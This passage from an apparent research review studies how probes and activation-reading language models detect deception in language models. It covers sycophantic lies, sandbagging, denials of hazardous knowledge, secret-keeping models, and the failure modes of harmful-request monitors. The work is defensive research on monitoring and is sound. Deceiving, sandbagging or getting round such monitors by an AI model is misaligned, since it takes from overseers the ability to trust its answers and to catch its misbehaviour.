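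The probe trained on both listeners may have done better partly because it saw more data, about 700 examples compared with about 350 for the other probe. That probe also needed labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught deceiving.

Even that probe did not find a general truth direction. When Jayabahu applied directions learned from stated bits to inferred bits, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma, while new probes trained on the inferred bits reached 1.000.

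Lampinen and colleagues (2026), cited by von Klinski and colleagues, showed that the direction representing truth in a model can also drift very far within one conversation. A probe trained on isolated statements could therefore be accurate at the first message and unreliable by the twentieth. Making the probe simpler doesn't address this, because it would still read the old direction, even though an equally simple probe may be able to read the new one.

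Training a new probe at each point can overstate such drift, because the probe can change even when the activations barely do. Jayabahu compared 14 versions of a system prompt on Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained separately for each version had AUROCs on the rival's conversations ranging from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained on a fifteenth version and then kept fixed, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14.

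### A test that separates truth from its correlates

A convincing test of a truth probe needs labelled statements on which truth and the suspected correlate disagree. If the correlate is popular belief, the test should include true and false statements, some of each widely believed and some widely disbelieved, all presented in the same kind of prompt. The researcher should fix the probe before the test and report its accuracy separately for the statements where truth and belief disagree. If the two agree on 95 per cent of the statements, a probe that tracks only belief will be 95 per cent accurate overall but wrong on every statement where they disagree.

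Kumar and colleagues measure how much a probe relies on a correlate of the concept it is meant to detect. They divide the probe's accuracy on cases where the concept and the correlate disagree by a clean probe's accuracy on the same cases. They train the clean probe on examples in which the correlate never varies, so the correlate cannot help it. The spuriousness score is the distance of this ratio from 1. If the probe is right on 60 per cent of the disagreements and the clean probe on 90 per cent, the score is |1 − 60/90|, or about 0.33. Comparing the two probes keeps a researcher from blaming the correlate for mistakes on statements that are hard to classify anyway.

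The disagreements should include cases in which the model represents truth only faintly, since Kumar and colleagues' theorem concerns those cases. Keeping at least one correlate out of the training data also helps. The new probe's perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because its training data included cases where each differed from truth. Its perfect score on Nora's private beliefs is better evidence, because no training example mentioned a character's beliefs.

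Distinguishing truth from these other signals requires someone who knows the right answers. Researchers can distinguish truth from popular belief by using common misconceptions, because experts know better than the public. They can distinguish it from a character's beliefs in the same way. But they cannot distinguish it from the human simulator's answers if the simulator imitates the best-informed people available, because those people would mislabel every statement the simulator gets wrong.

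## Whether more expressive readouts transfer better to new situations

An expressive readout can represent rules that a linear probe cannot, and some of those rules might hold in new situations where the linear probe fails. But it can also represent more rules that fit the training data and fail elsewhere.

Suppose a layer encodes a number a. On ordinary topics, a is 1 when the model lies and −1 when it is honest, and on hazardous topics the signs reverse. The layer also encodes c, which is 1 for hazardous topics and −1 for ordinary ones. The product −a · c is then 1 for every lie and −1 for every honest answer. This is another version of exclusive-or, so a linear probe cannot compute it. A quadratic probe can, because it also reads products of activations.

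Now suppose all the training examples are on ordinary topics. Since c is always −1, a and −a · c are equal on every example. The quadratic probe with the smallest squared weights gives them equal weight, so it computes 0.5a − 0.5a · c. On hazardous topics this is 0 for every answer, which makes the probe useless there. A linear probe trained on the same data would compute a and get every answer on hazardous topics backwards. The quadratic probe's failure is better than reliably wrong answers, but it could learn the right rule only from examples on hazardous topics.

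### Seven probes on four kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared seven types of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, an open model. Their training data included examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and for the main comparison they used only its fabrications. They tested the probes on four datasets in which models lie for other reasons:

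- **Convincing game.** The model follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself, for example that it is human.
- **Gender secret.** The model knows the user's gender from fine-tuning but denies knowing it.
- **Harm-pressure choice.** In a harmful context, such as a request for help with a bioweapon, the model picks an answer that contradicts what it answered before.
- **Harm-pressure report.** The model denies knowing how to do a hazardous task that it does know how to do.

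Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for activations a fifth of the way through the model's layers, then for activations two thirds of the way through.

| Test dataset | Logistic regression | Difference of means | Two-dimensional | Quadratic | Follow-up question | Follow-up question, trained within each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.62 / 0.44 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.54 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
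| Gender secret | 0.40 / 0.56 | 0.44 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.61 | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.43 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 / 0.31 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.52 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.82 |
| Harm-pressure report | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.14 / 0.19 | 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.12 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The two-dimensional probe uses Bürger and colleagues' pair of directions for truth and negation. The follow-up probes apply logistic regression to the final token after the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the filled-in answer "No" are added. The seventh probe, which repeatedly finds a direction and deletes it from the activations, averaged 0.47.

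The average of 0.47 is close to chance because it combines fairly good scores on the convincing game with below-chance scores on the harm-pressure report. Logistic regression scores 0.13 on the harm-pressure report, which means it rates the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in 87 per cent of pairs. Reversing its output would correct this but lower its score on the convincing game from 0.84 to 0.16. A researcher would need labelled lies of the new kind to know whether to reverse the scores.

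Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents fabrications and denials of hazardous knowledge in opposite ways. The probe might instead be tracking something like caution. A model that falsely says it doesn't know how to make a weapon sounds much like one that properly declines to help, and a probe that scored such replies as honest would also produce a reversed signal.

The quadratic probe scored as badly as the others on the harm-pressure report, and in the deeper layer it scored 0.17 lower than logistic regression on the convincing game. The two-dimensional probe averaged only 0.01 higher than logistic regression, and the researchers ran no significance tests.

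The last two columns both report linear probes on the same activations. Probes trained on other lies average 0.41, while probes trained on half of the test dataset and tested on the held-out half average 0.93. A weighted sum can therefore separate lies from honest answers in each dataset, and the probes trained on other lies failed because they learned the wrong weights.

The average of 0.93 doesn't show that the successful probes detect deception. If the lies in the gender dataset are all denials, for instance, a probe could score 1.00 by detecting denials. Each dataset also had its own probe, so the average doesn't show that the same weights would work on all four.

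In a second experiment, on Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe averaged 0.54 and logistic regression 0.49. Most of the quadratic probe's advantage came from the harm-pressure report, where it scored 0.54 on ordinary activations and logistic regression scored 0.35. Switching to the quadratic probe there replaced a misleading result with a roughly useless one, as it does in the example with a and c, though the cause may be different. This experiment also used omissions and exaggerations for training, so the change of model may not be the only reason the results differed.

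### Which lies share a direction

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single direction can detect many kinds of truth and lying. They applied linear probes to Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical claims, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. They also built two datasets of lies.

For sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted the second answer as a lie if the model switched to the user's view. For what they call expectation-inverted lies, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then followed the prompt with true or false statements. The user expects falsehoods, so they labelled the true statements as lies.

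A probe trained on any of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four and on most of the earlier honesty tests it was tested on. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and inverted lies, and a probe trained on inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of statement.

The labels help explain the score of 0.28. In the inverted training data, true statements are labeled as lies, so a probe that learned to read truth from them would rank every ordinary statement backwards and score 0. The probe seems to have partly learned this. A truth probe arguably should fail on inverted lies, because it should classify a true statement as true whatever the user expects. The failure on sycophantic lies is more worrying, because there the model abandons its own earlier answer.

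Ying and colleagues trained a single linear probe on all the kinds together, and it did about as well on each as the best probe trained on one kind. True statements have opposite labels in the inverted dataset and the ordinary ones, so the correct label is an exclusive-or of truth and prompt type. As in Jayabahu's game, a linear probe's success therefore suggests that the activations also encode something closer to honesty itself, or at least something that correlates with it in these datasets.

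But this does not test transfer, because the training data included both kinds of lie that had caused trouble. The researchers warn that a detector trained on many kinds of deception may still miss new ones.

They also explain why a probe trained on one kind of statement can fail even though a general direction exists. They first found five general directions, all at right angles, that each separated true from false fairly well across all the datasets. The first was 85 to 100 per cent accurate, depending on the dataset. After removing these directions and others shared by several kinds of statement, they could still train accurate probes on a single kind, but those probes were close to chance on the others. A model can therefore have both general truth directions and ones specific to a kind of statement. If all the training data are of one kind, both fit the labels, and the probe may learn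 a mixture.

To predict which probes would transfer, the researchers compared the weights of a probe trained on one dataset, w₁, with those of a probe trained on the test dataset, w₂:

(w₁ · Σw₂) / √((w₁ · Σw₁)(w₂ · Σw₂))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine of the angle between the weights. The ordinary cosine treats every dimension equally, although the activations vary substantially in fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions.

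The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The second probe is nearly always right on that data, so it is not very surprising that the first does well when their scores agree. Researchers also can't use the measure to anticipate problems in a new situation, because training the second probe requires labels from that situation.

Further training can change which lies share a direction in a model's internals. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, which had only learned to predict text. After chat training, the scores were 0.62 and 0.59. Probes can also fail when developers train a model against them.

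### Choosing directions that transfer

If the activations contain both general and specific directions, a probe might transfer better when restricted to the general ones. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained linear probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on two sets of insider-trading scenarios and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

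Probes trained on the full activations scored 0.706 and 0.874 on the insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. New probes trained on each test dataset, using only the top 100 principal components (the main directions of variation) of the role-playing activations, scored around 0.94 and 0.95 for insider trading and 0.87 for sandbagging. These components therefore contained the necessary information, even though they were computed without data from the new situations.

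Next they searched for the components that transferred best. Starting with none, they repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test dataset. The probe's weights always came from the role-playing data. The search stopped at an average of 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset. They then scored the resulting probes on test-dataset examples that the search had not used. The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

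Limiting the number of components would not have been enough. When Yoo and Skapars used the same number of components but chose those with the most variation, the probes did much worse on these two datasets. There are about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 14 components out of 100, and each gives a linear probe with 14 weights. Identifying one of them takes about 55 bits of information, which a limit on the number of weights doesn't provide.

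Using only the components that the role-playing probe weighted most heavily produced about the same transfer as using the full activations. Even choosing the components that mattered most to a probe trained on the test data didn't reliably help, and on sandbagging the result was worse than guessing. This could happen if a component separates lies from honest answers in both situations but in opposite directions, because training on the role-playing data would then give its weight the wrong sign for the test data.

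The researchers had more success when they used descriptions to select components. For each component, they gave a language model the 8 role-playing examples with the highest values and the 8 with the lowest. The model described the difference, and a language-model judge rated from 1 to 10 how well the component was likely to generalise. No component scored above 6. The researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs and trained a probe on those.

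This probe scored 0.881 on the harder insider-trading set, closing 78 per cent of the gap between the original probe and the one that used test labels to choose its components. On sandbagging it scored 0.662 and closed 25 per cent of the gap. The easier insider-trading set had too little room for improvement to be informative. The descriptions seem to provide some of the missing information, perhaps because a language model has already learned which differences are peculiar to role-play. But the evidence comes from one model and one training dataset, and the method helped least on sandbagging, which differs most from role-play.

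### Where expressive probes do better

The best evidence for expressive probes comes from monitors that detect harmful requests. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extended a linear probe with higher powers of weighted sums:

w₀ + w · h + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · h)ᵏ

The power k runs from 2 to 5, and each power has 64 learned directions u, each with its own coefficient λ. Squares are enough to express the product of two activations, because x · y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4. On activations of width 4,096, the full polynomial has about 1.05 million weights. The researchers trained the linear part first, froze it, and then added one power at a time.

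The probes were trained on WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training prompts. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags.

| Model | Linear | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.48 |

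These gains are small. On Qwen, the polynomial was 1.85 points better on prompts held out from the training data, but almost all of that advantage disappeared on the separate test set.

The gains were larger on prompts from other datasets, though Oldfield and colleagues tested this on only one model, Gemma. On ToxicChat, a set of 5,083 real user prompts, the polynomial had an F1 score of 57.66, compared with 46.27 for the linear probe. It flagged more of the toxic prompts (82.24 per cent, compared with 78.69) and fewer of the harmless ones (7.99 per cent, compared with 12.53). Only about 7 per cent of the prompts are toxic, so the polynomial caught roughly a dozen more toxic prompts and raised about 200 fewer false alarms. Changing the linear probe's threshold could have improved one of these rates only by worsening the other. On a third dataset, from OpenAI, the polynomial's F1 score was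 69.02 and the linear probe's was 66.27.

This is evidence that expressivity can help with transfer. However, the researchers had tens of thousands of training examples and did not test small training sets, where they expect the polynomial may need more regularisation to prevent overfitting. Moustafa and colleagues used a quadratic version of the same probe with 1,000 examples from DolusChat, and this small number may partly explain the probe's poor results on Mistral.

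Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied a different change, from short prompts to long ones. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's models. Training on long prompts is expensive, so they wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

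The simplest probe scores each token linearly and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 tokens of an attack request, each with a score of 10, and 999,000 tokens of harmless code, each with a score of −1. The average is about −0.99, so the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens instead gives 10.

In rough terms, the selected probe processes each token with a small neural network, takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as the score. An attention probe also uses a small network and a weighted average, but over the whole prompt. All figures in the table are percentages.

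| Probe | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | False alarms on harmless conversations about security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average score | 99.13 | 0.5 | 8.20 |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 75.41 |
| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.28 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 4.92 |
| Selected probe | 3.03 | 1.23 | 11.48 |

The two linear probes have the same form and training method. They differ only in how they combine the token scores when in use, and this difference reduced the share of attacks missed from 99.13 to 1.73 per cent. The attention probe is more expressive than either, but it missed most of the attacks until it was trained on long prompts, which took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

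Expressivity seems to matter more for false alarms. The linear probe with the running average flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security, while the selected probe flagged about one in nine. The selected probe also combines tokens differently, so its small network may not account for all of the improvement.

The comparison may also be unfair to the linear probes. Kramár and colleagues tested their methods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, using activations from Gemma-2 9B. Their attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.94 and their linear probe 0.79. But logistic regression from an earlier study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), scored 0.93, so better training closed nearly all of the gap without a more expressive probe. Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's poor result to training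 settings chosen for much larger probes, and the linear probes in the Gemini experiment may have had the same disadvantage.

### Scarce, noisy and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probing by comparing probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly on Gemma-2-9B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which here had between about 16,000 and 1 million entries. Many of these features appear to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as mentions of living rooms, so a probe that can use only a few of them might be less likely to learn a spurious signal.

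Such a probe is hard to place on a scale from simple to expressive. It takes a weighted sum of only 16 or 128 features, but the autoencoder computes those features with a non-linear function of the activations.

The team tested three kinds of difficult training data. They varied the number of examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent, and the share of wrong labels from none to half. For the first two, they used validation data to choose the best method for each task from a set that included logistic regression, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, then repeated the choice with sparse-autoencoder probes added. For wrong labels, they compared a sparse-autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The sparse-autoencoder probes produced no meaningful average improvement in any condition.

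The most relevant test of transfer used eight tasks in which the test data differed from the training data. In some, the text was translated into another language, and in another, cartoon characters replaced historical figures. Logistic regression on the ordinary activations generally did better than the sparse-autoencoder probe, so features that people can recognise do not automatically transfer well. Moustafa and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from such features in detecting lies.

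Selecting features by their descriptions gave more encouraging results, as it did for Yoo and Skapars. In two of the tasks with shifted data, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight features by relevance. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in the other.

They did not use validation data to choose a method for the shifted tasks, because those data resembled the training data and not the test data. The same problem arises whenever someone chooses how expressive a probe should be. Validation on familiar examples favours the probe that fits them best, but a more expressive probe may be using its extra capacity to fit something that changes in a new situation.

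### Data, directions and expressivity

In these results, training data matter most for detecting lies. On Mistral, training on the right kind of lie raised a linear probe's average AUROC from 0.41 to 0.93. The probes trained on other lies all had averages within 0.07 of one another. On Llama, choosing better directions raised the AUROC by more than 0.2 on the two harder datasets, but the largest gains depended on labels from the test situation. Choosing directions is also mostly a data problem, since varied examples are the usual way to find which directions keep their meaning in new situations.

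Varied training data helps only if it separates the target from whatever else the probe could track. Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best option on any of their test datasets. The mixture added new forms of lying, but it may not have included situations where a cautious reply is the dishonest one.

A more expressive probe probably helps more with detecting harmful requests than with reading truth. A monitor that flags requests for malware is useful even if its probe computes whether a request is harmful instead of reading the model's own judgment, so the usual objection to expressive probes hardly applies. Researchers can also collect many thousands of labelled requests, enough to train an expressive probe. The objection does apply to a probe meant to show what a model represents as true, and researchers lack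 comparable labelled data for training one.

None of these studies tested the most promising case for expressive lie detectors, which is training on many kinds of lie and testing on a kind left out. Ying and colleagues had varied data but used only linear probes. Moustafa and colleagues used a range of probes, but their added training lies came from a single dataset. If a quadratic probe trained on all the other kinds of lie detected sycophantic lies better than a linear probe trained on the same lies, that would be good evidence that using only linear probes had limited transfer.

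## Whether language models that read activations report or invent

The most expressive readouts in use are language models. A linear probe answers one question, while a second copy of Llama-3.1-8B, with its eight billion weights, can attempt any question a researcher types. But those weights also contain a great deal of information about the world, so a correct answer may depend little on what the first model represents.

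Researchers call the model under study the target, and the model that reads its activations the verbaliser.

### How a language model learns to read activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, introduced the task of answering open-ended questions about activations. They train a verbaliser in four steps:

1. A commercial language model writes an instruction for an assistant, such as to act like a pirate, along with questions about the assistant and their answers.
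2. The target processes a conversation governed by the instruction, and the researchers record its activations at one layer.
3. They insert these activations into a copy of the target, followed by a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?"
4. Training adjusts the copy until it gives the written answer.

In some examples, the activations come only from the user's message or the reply, so the verbaliser has to infer the instruction from its effects on later tokens.

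Barez and colleagues question how far this learned translation generalises. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to make it general by training on about a million varied examples. They kept Pan and colleagues' questions and added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. They also trained the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens immediately before or after the ones whose activations it received.

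The oracle's prompt contains a question mark as a placeholder for each activation vector v. After the second layer, the researchers add v to the vector h that the oracle has computed at that position:

h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

This gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can accept vectors from any layer. For example, if h has length 20 and v has length 300, v shrinks to length 20 before the addition.

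Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. The oracles had never received activations from a fine-tuned model. For models that hint at a secret word, an oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that reads internals. For models that secretly follow an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59 per cent and the earlier method 52 per cent. The second result is weaker evidence because the instruction is in the prompt, so an oracle that recovered the prompt's text could in principle do the decoding itself.

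The oracles matched or beat the best methods that only question the model on two of the three kinds of secret.

### Answering without the target's knowledge

Suppose the target reads a sentence about New Zealand, and the verbaliser, asked for the country's currency, answers "the New Zealand dollar". The verbaliser may have found the currency in the activations, or it may have found only "New Zealand" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. In the second case, the answer is no evidence of what the target knows.

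In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested whether verbalisers convey privileged information, which they define as information someone can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model.

The first test used six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations, such as which company makes a product. A verbaliser trained by Pan and colleagues' method averaged 0.64 on Llama, and so did an ordinary copy of Llama that received only the original text. On Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, the verbaliser scored 0.61 and the model with only the text scored 0.68.

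The verbaliser never sees the text, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the text could be recovered from the target's activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from them, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama. Reconstructions from every token's activations were almost word for word, and Llama's average accuracy was again 0.64. A single token's activation preserved the gist. For example, one model reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005."

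These results show that the earlier evaluations could not have detected whether verbalisers work by reconstructing the input, though they don't prove that verbalisers do. The same problem arises when an Activation Oracle is trained to label statements true or false, because it could recover the statement and check it against the oracle's own knowledge. Training it to predict earlier tokens also teaches it to recover text. Since the oracle starts as a copy of the target, the two would give the same answers on most facts about cities anyway.

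### When the target and the verbaliser know different things

Li and colleagues therefore taught target models facts about 72 invented people. In one version, the facts fit the person's name, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. In a second, the facts were shuffled, so he came from France and liked skiing. In a third, both the names and the facts were made up; for example, Gravos Brixuna came from Veloria. The target then read only "My name is" and the name, and the verbaliser had to answer questions about the person. The table gives the accuracy for country of origin on Llama.

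| Facts the target learned | Ordinary model with only the text | Verbaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Made up | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The verbaliser does better in the first row, although part of its lead may come from giving shorter answers, since an answer counted only if it appeared within 20 tokens. The shuffled version shows that it was probably guessing facts from the names, for example that a man called Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan. The shuffled target had not learned the facts that fit the names, yet the verbaliser's answers about that target had an accuracy of 0.94 when scored against those facts.

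The zeros in the last row are harder to interpret, because a verbaliser can't report what the activations don't contain. The target could complete 86 per cent of sentences about these people's countries, so it had learned the facts, but it may not retrieve them when it reads only a name. In a later version with at most ten possible answers to each question, linear probes averaged only about 25 per cent on people outside their training data, compared with at least 10 per cent for random guessing.

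The clearest evidence of invention comes from the reverse arrangement, in which the verbaliser had learned the made-up facts and the target had not. A faithful verbaliser should have scored about zero, but this one's accuracy ranged from 0.12 for countries to 0.45 for favourite foods. The correct answers must have come from the verbaliser itself.

### Testing an oracle on facts it never learned

Defenders of verbalisers can accept all this and argue that better training would fix it. Researchers can test a verbaliser on facts that only the target model has, and a verbaliser that passes can then answer questions for which nobody has trained a probe.

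For the first part of the reply, Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled test with 100 invented people. They taught a copy of the target model facts about these people, then read its activations with an oracle trained only on the original model. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent with an untrained oracle to about 14 per cent with a fully trained one. On Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35 per cent, but broader training made no clear difference.

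Fourteen per cent is low, but probably better than guessing. Many of the answers apply to only three to five of the 100 people, so giving the same answer every time would usually score 3 to 5 per cent. The low score may be partly due to the fine-tuned models being read, which answered over 80 per cent of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

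The untrained oracle isn't an ideal baseline, because training could improve an oracle's guesses as well as its reading of activations. A more informative baseline would be the trained oracle's score when given the original model's activations on the same names. The original model has no information about these people, so any correct answers would be guesses. The difference between the trained oracle's scores on the two models would measure how much it had read from the fine-tuned target.

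### Testing an oracle on a question without a probe

A model that Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned to give risky financial advice illustrates the second part of the reply. Half of its training data was ordinary chat, so it behaved mostly normally elsewhere. They gave the original and fine-tuned models the same innocuous prompt, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and passed the difference to an oracle with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An auditor, also a language model, used the oracle's answer to guess what the fine-tuning had changed.

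Across six models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice, the auditor averaged 2 out of 5, the score given for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. A fixed probe could have identified the subject only if someone had already suspected bad financial advice and collected examples of it. Reconstructing the prompt would not have helped the oracle much, since the prompt was innocuous and the same for both models.

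This is a better test of the reply than the seven new classification datasets on which the oracles also did well. Those datasets include tasks such as identifying a text's language or a news story's topic, which anyone could do after recovering the text. But an earlier method for comparing models also scored about 2 out of 5. A score above 2 required recognising that something was wrong with the model, and neither method averaged above 2. The oracle's advantage was convenience, because the earlier method needed about 100 tuning runs for each task.

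Both examples partly support the reply. An oracle can report things that are in neither the prompt nor its own training data, but not reliably. Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often give wrong answers and usually answer even when their confidence is low.

### Checking a description by rebuilding the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to train a verbaliser without any written answers. The verbaliser describes an activation h in ordinary English, and a second language model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild h from the description alone. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor produces its estimate ĥ by applying a learned linear map and offset to its own activation at the last token of a fixed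 prompt containing the description. The verbaliser's reward is higher when the squared error |h − ĥ|² is lower, so a description that omits important information should earn a lower reward.

The descriptions were readable and informative on three of Anthropic's Claude models. But according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), they contained false claims about the text the target had read, and the rate of these claims did not fall with training.

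The reward allows the verbaliser to invent descriptions. Suppose it writes "a letter from Vienna" whenever the target reads a complaint about a hotel. The reconstructor can learn to turn that phrase into the activation for a hotel complaint, so the reconstruction would be excellent even though the description is false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites related evidence from Chalnev, whose decoder wrote descriptions that picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

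Newer evaluations test for knowledge that a model doesn't state when asked. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by writers with nine native languages, since a writer's native language helps predict the next word but an assistant has probably not learned to mention it. This tests whether a description brings out something useful. But the clues are in the essay, so the test can't show where the answer came from without a comparison with a model that reads the essay itself.

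*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder trained on one model explains nearly as much of the variation in the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions as in the original's. Researchers could therefore run a stricter test by teaching a fact to the target alone, as in the test with invented people. They would still have to check whether the fact appears in the description, because a single fact may account for very little of the variation.

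### Controls in place of a limit

A verbaliser with only a few thousand weights can't be expected to answer questions in English. Researchers therefore need controls to establish that its answers came from the target model, which a complexity limit was supposed to guarantee.

The most useful test keeps the text, the question and the verbaliser the same and changes only the facts the target was trained on. Li and colleagues suggest a similar test. Suppose researchers train one copy of the target on the fact that Mohammad Aziz comes from France and another on the fact that he comes from China. Both copies read "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a verbaliser trained on neither fact uses each copy's activations to answer which country he comes from. If it answers "France" for the first copy and "China" for the second, and does the same for many other people, its answers depend on what the copies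 learned. If it answers "Pakistan" both times, it is relying on the name. Researchers could subtract the accuracy on mismatched copies from the accuracy on matched ones, much as selectivity subtracts accuracy on a control task.

A model used for comparison, without access to activations, must also get as many guesses as the method being tested. Patchscopes, an older method that needs no training, inserts an activation into each layer of a model in turn, and a question counts as correct if any of the outputs contains the answer. On the shuffled facts, it scored 0.24 for favourite sports and 0.27 for board games. An ordinary model given no activations scored 0.19 on both with the same number of attempts, so much of Patchscopes' score could come from repeated guessing rather than privileged information.

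Leading questions can show when a verbaliser's answers come from the question instead of the activations. When the target model's input was about a New Zealand coin and the question stated that the currency must be the shekel, the verbaliser answered that it was the shekel. A milder suggestion that the currency was the forint did not produce the same kind of error.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) has the verbaliser write out what it reads in the activations before anyone asks a question. A separate model then answers from that text alone, so the question can't influence the reading, although the second model can still add knowledge of its own. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) checks each claim in a description against the text given to the target model. This works for claims about the input, but there is usually no passage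 against which to check a claim about what the target believes or wants.

The test with two copies can show that an answer depends on the target's activations, but it doesn't rule out one of the original worries, that the verbaliser computed the answer from them itself. In the negation example, teaching one copy of the target that Paris is in Japan would change whether an early layer encodes the city and country as matching. A verbaliser that combined this with the presence of "not" would change its answer too, even though neither copy had represented the sentence's truth at that layer. Training a linear probe on the same layer would help, because if the probe fails and the verbaliser succeeds, the verbaliser may be doing the computation itself.

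The two-copy test also requires facts that researchers can plant. A verbaliser could pass the test for every planted fact and still answer like the human simulator about a tampered camera, a case where nobody knows the right answer.

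## Whether causal tests can replace a limit on complexity

Researchers can also check a readout as Marks and Tegmark did, by changing the activations it reads and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. A readout should fail such a causal test if it has found information the model doesn't use, but a complex enough readout can pass one on a network that has learned nothing. Causal tests therefore don't avoid the debate over how simple a probe should be, though they had seemed to.

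### Swapping a variable between two inputs

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The task is to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, so the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm stores whether each pair matches in a separate variable, then compares the two variables.

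They also describe a small network with weights set by hand. For inputs that are each 0 or 1, two of its units handle the first pair:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Two units compare x₁ and x₂. Both are 0 if the inputs match, and one of them is 1 if they don't. Two more units do the same for x₃ and x₄. The rest of the network outputs "yes" if both pairs have a non-zero unit or neither does.

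To test whether h₁ and h₂ together represent the first variable, a researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copies h₁ and h₂ from the source run into the base run.

| Run | Inputs | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 1, 0 | yes | no | no |
| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | no | yes | no |
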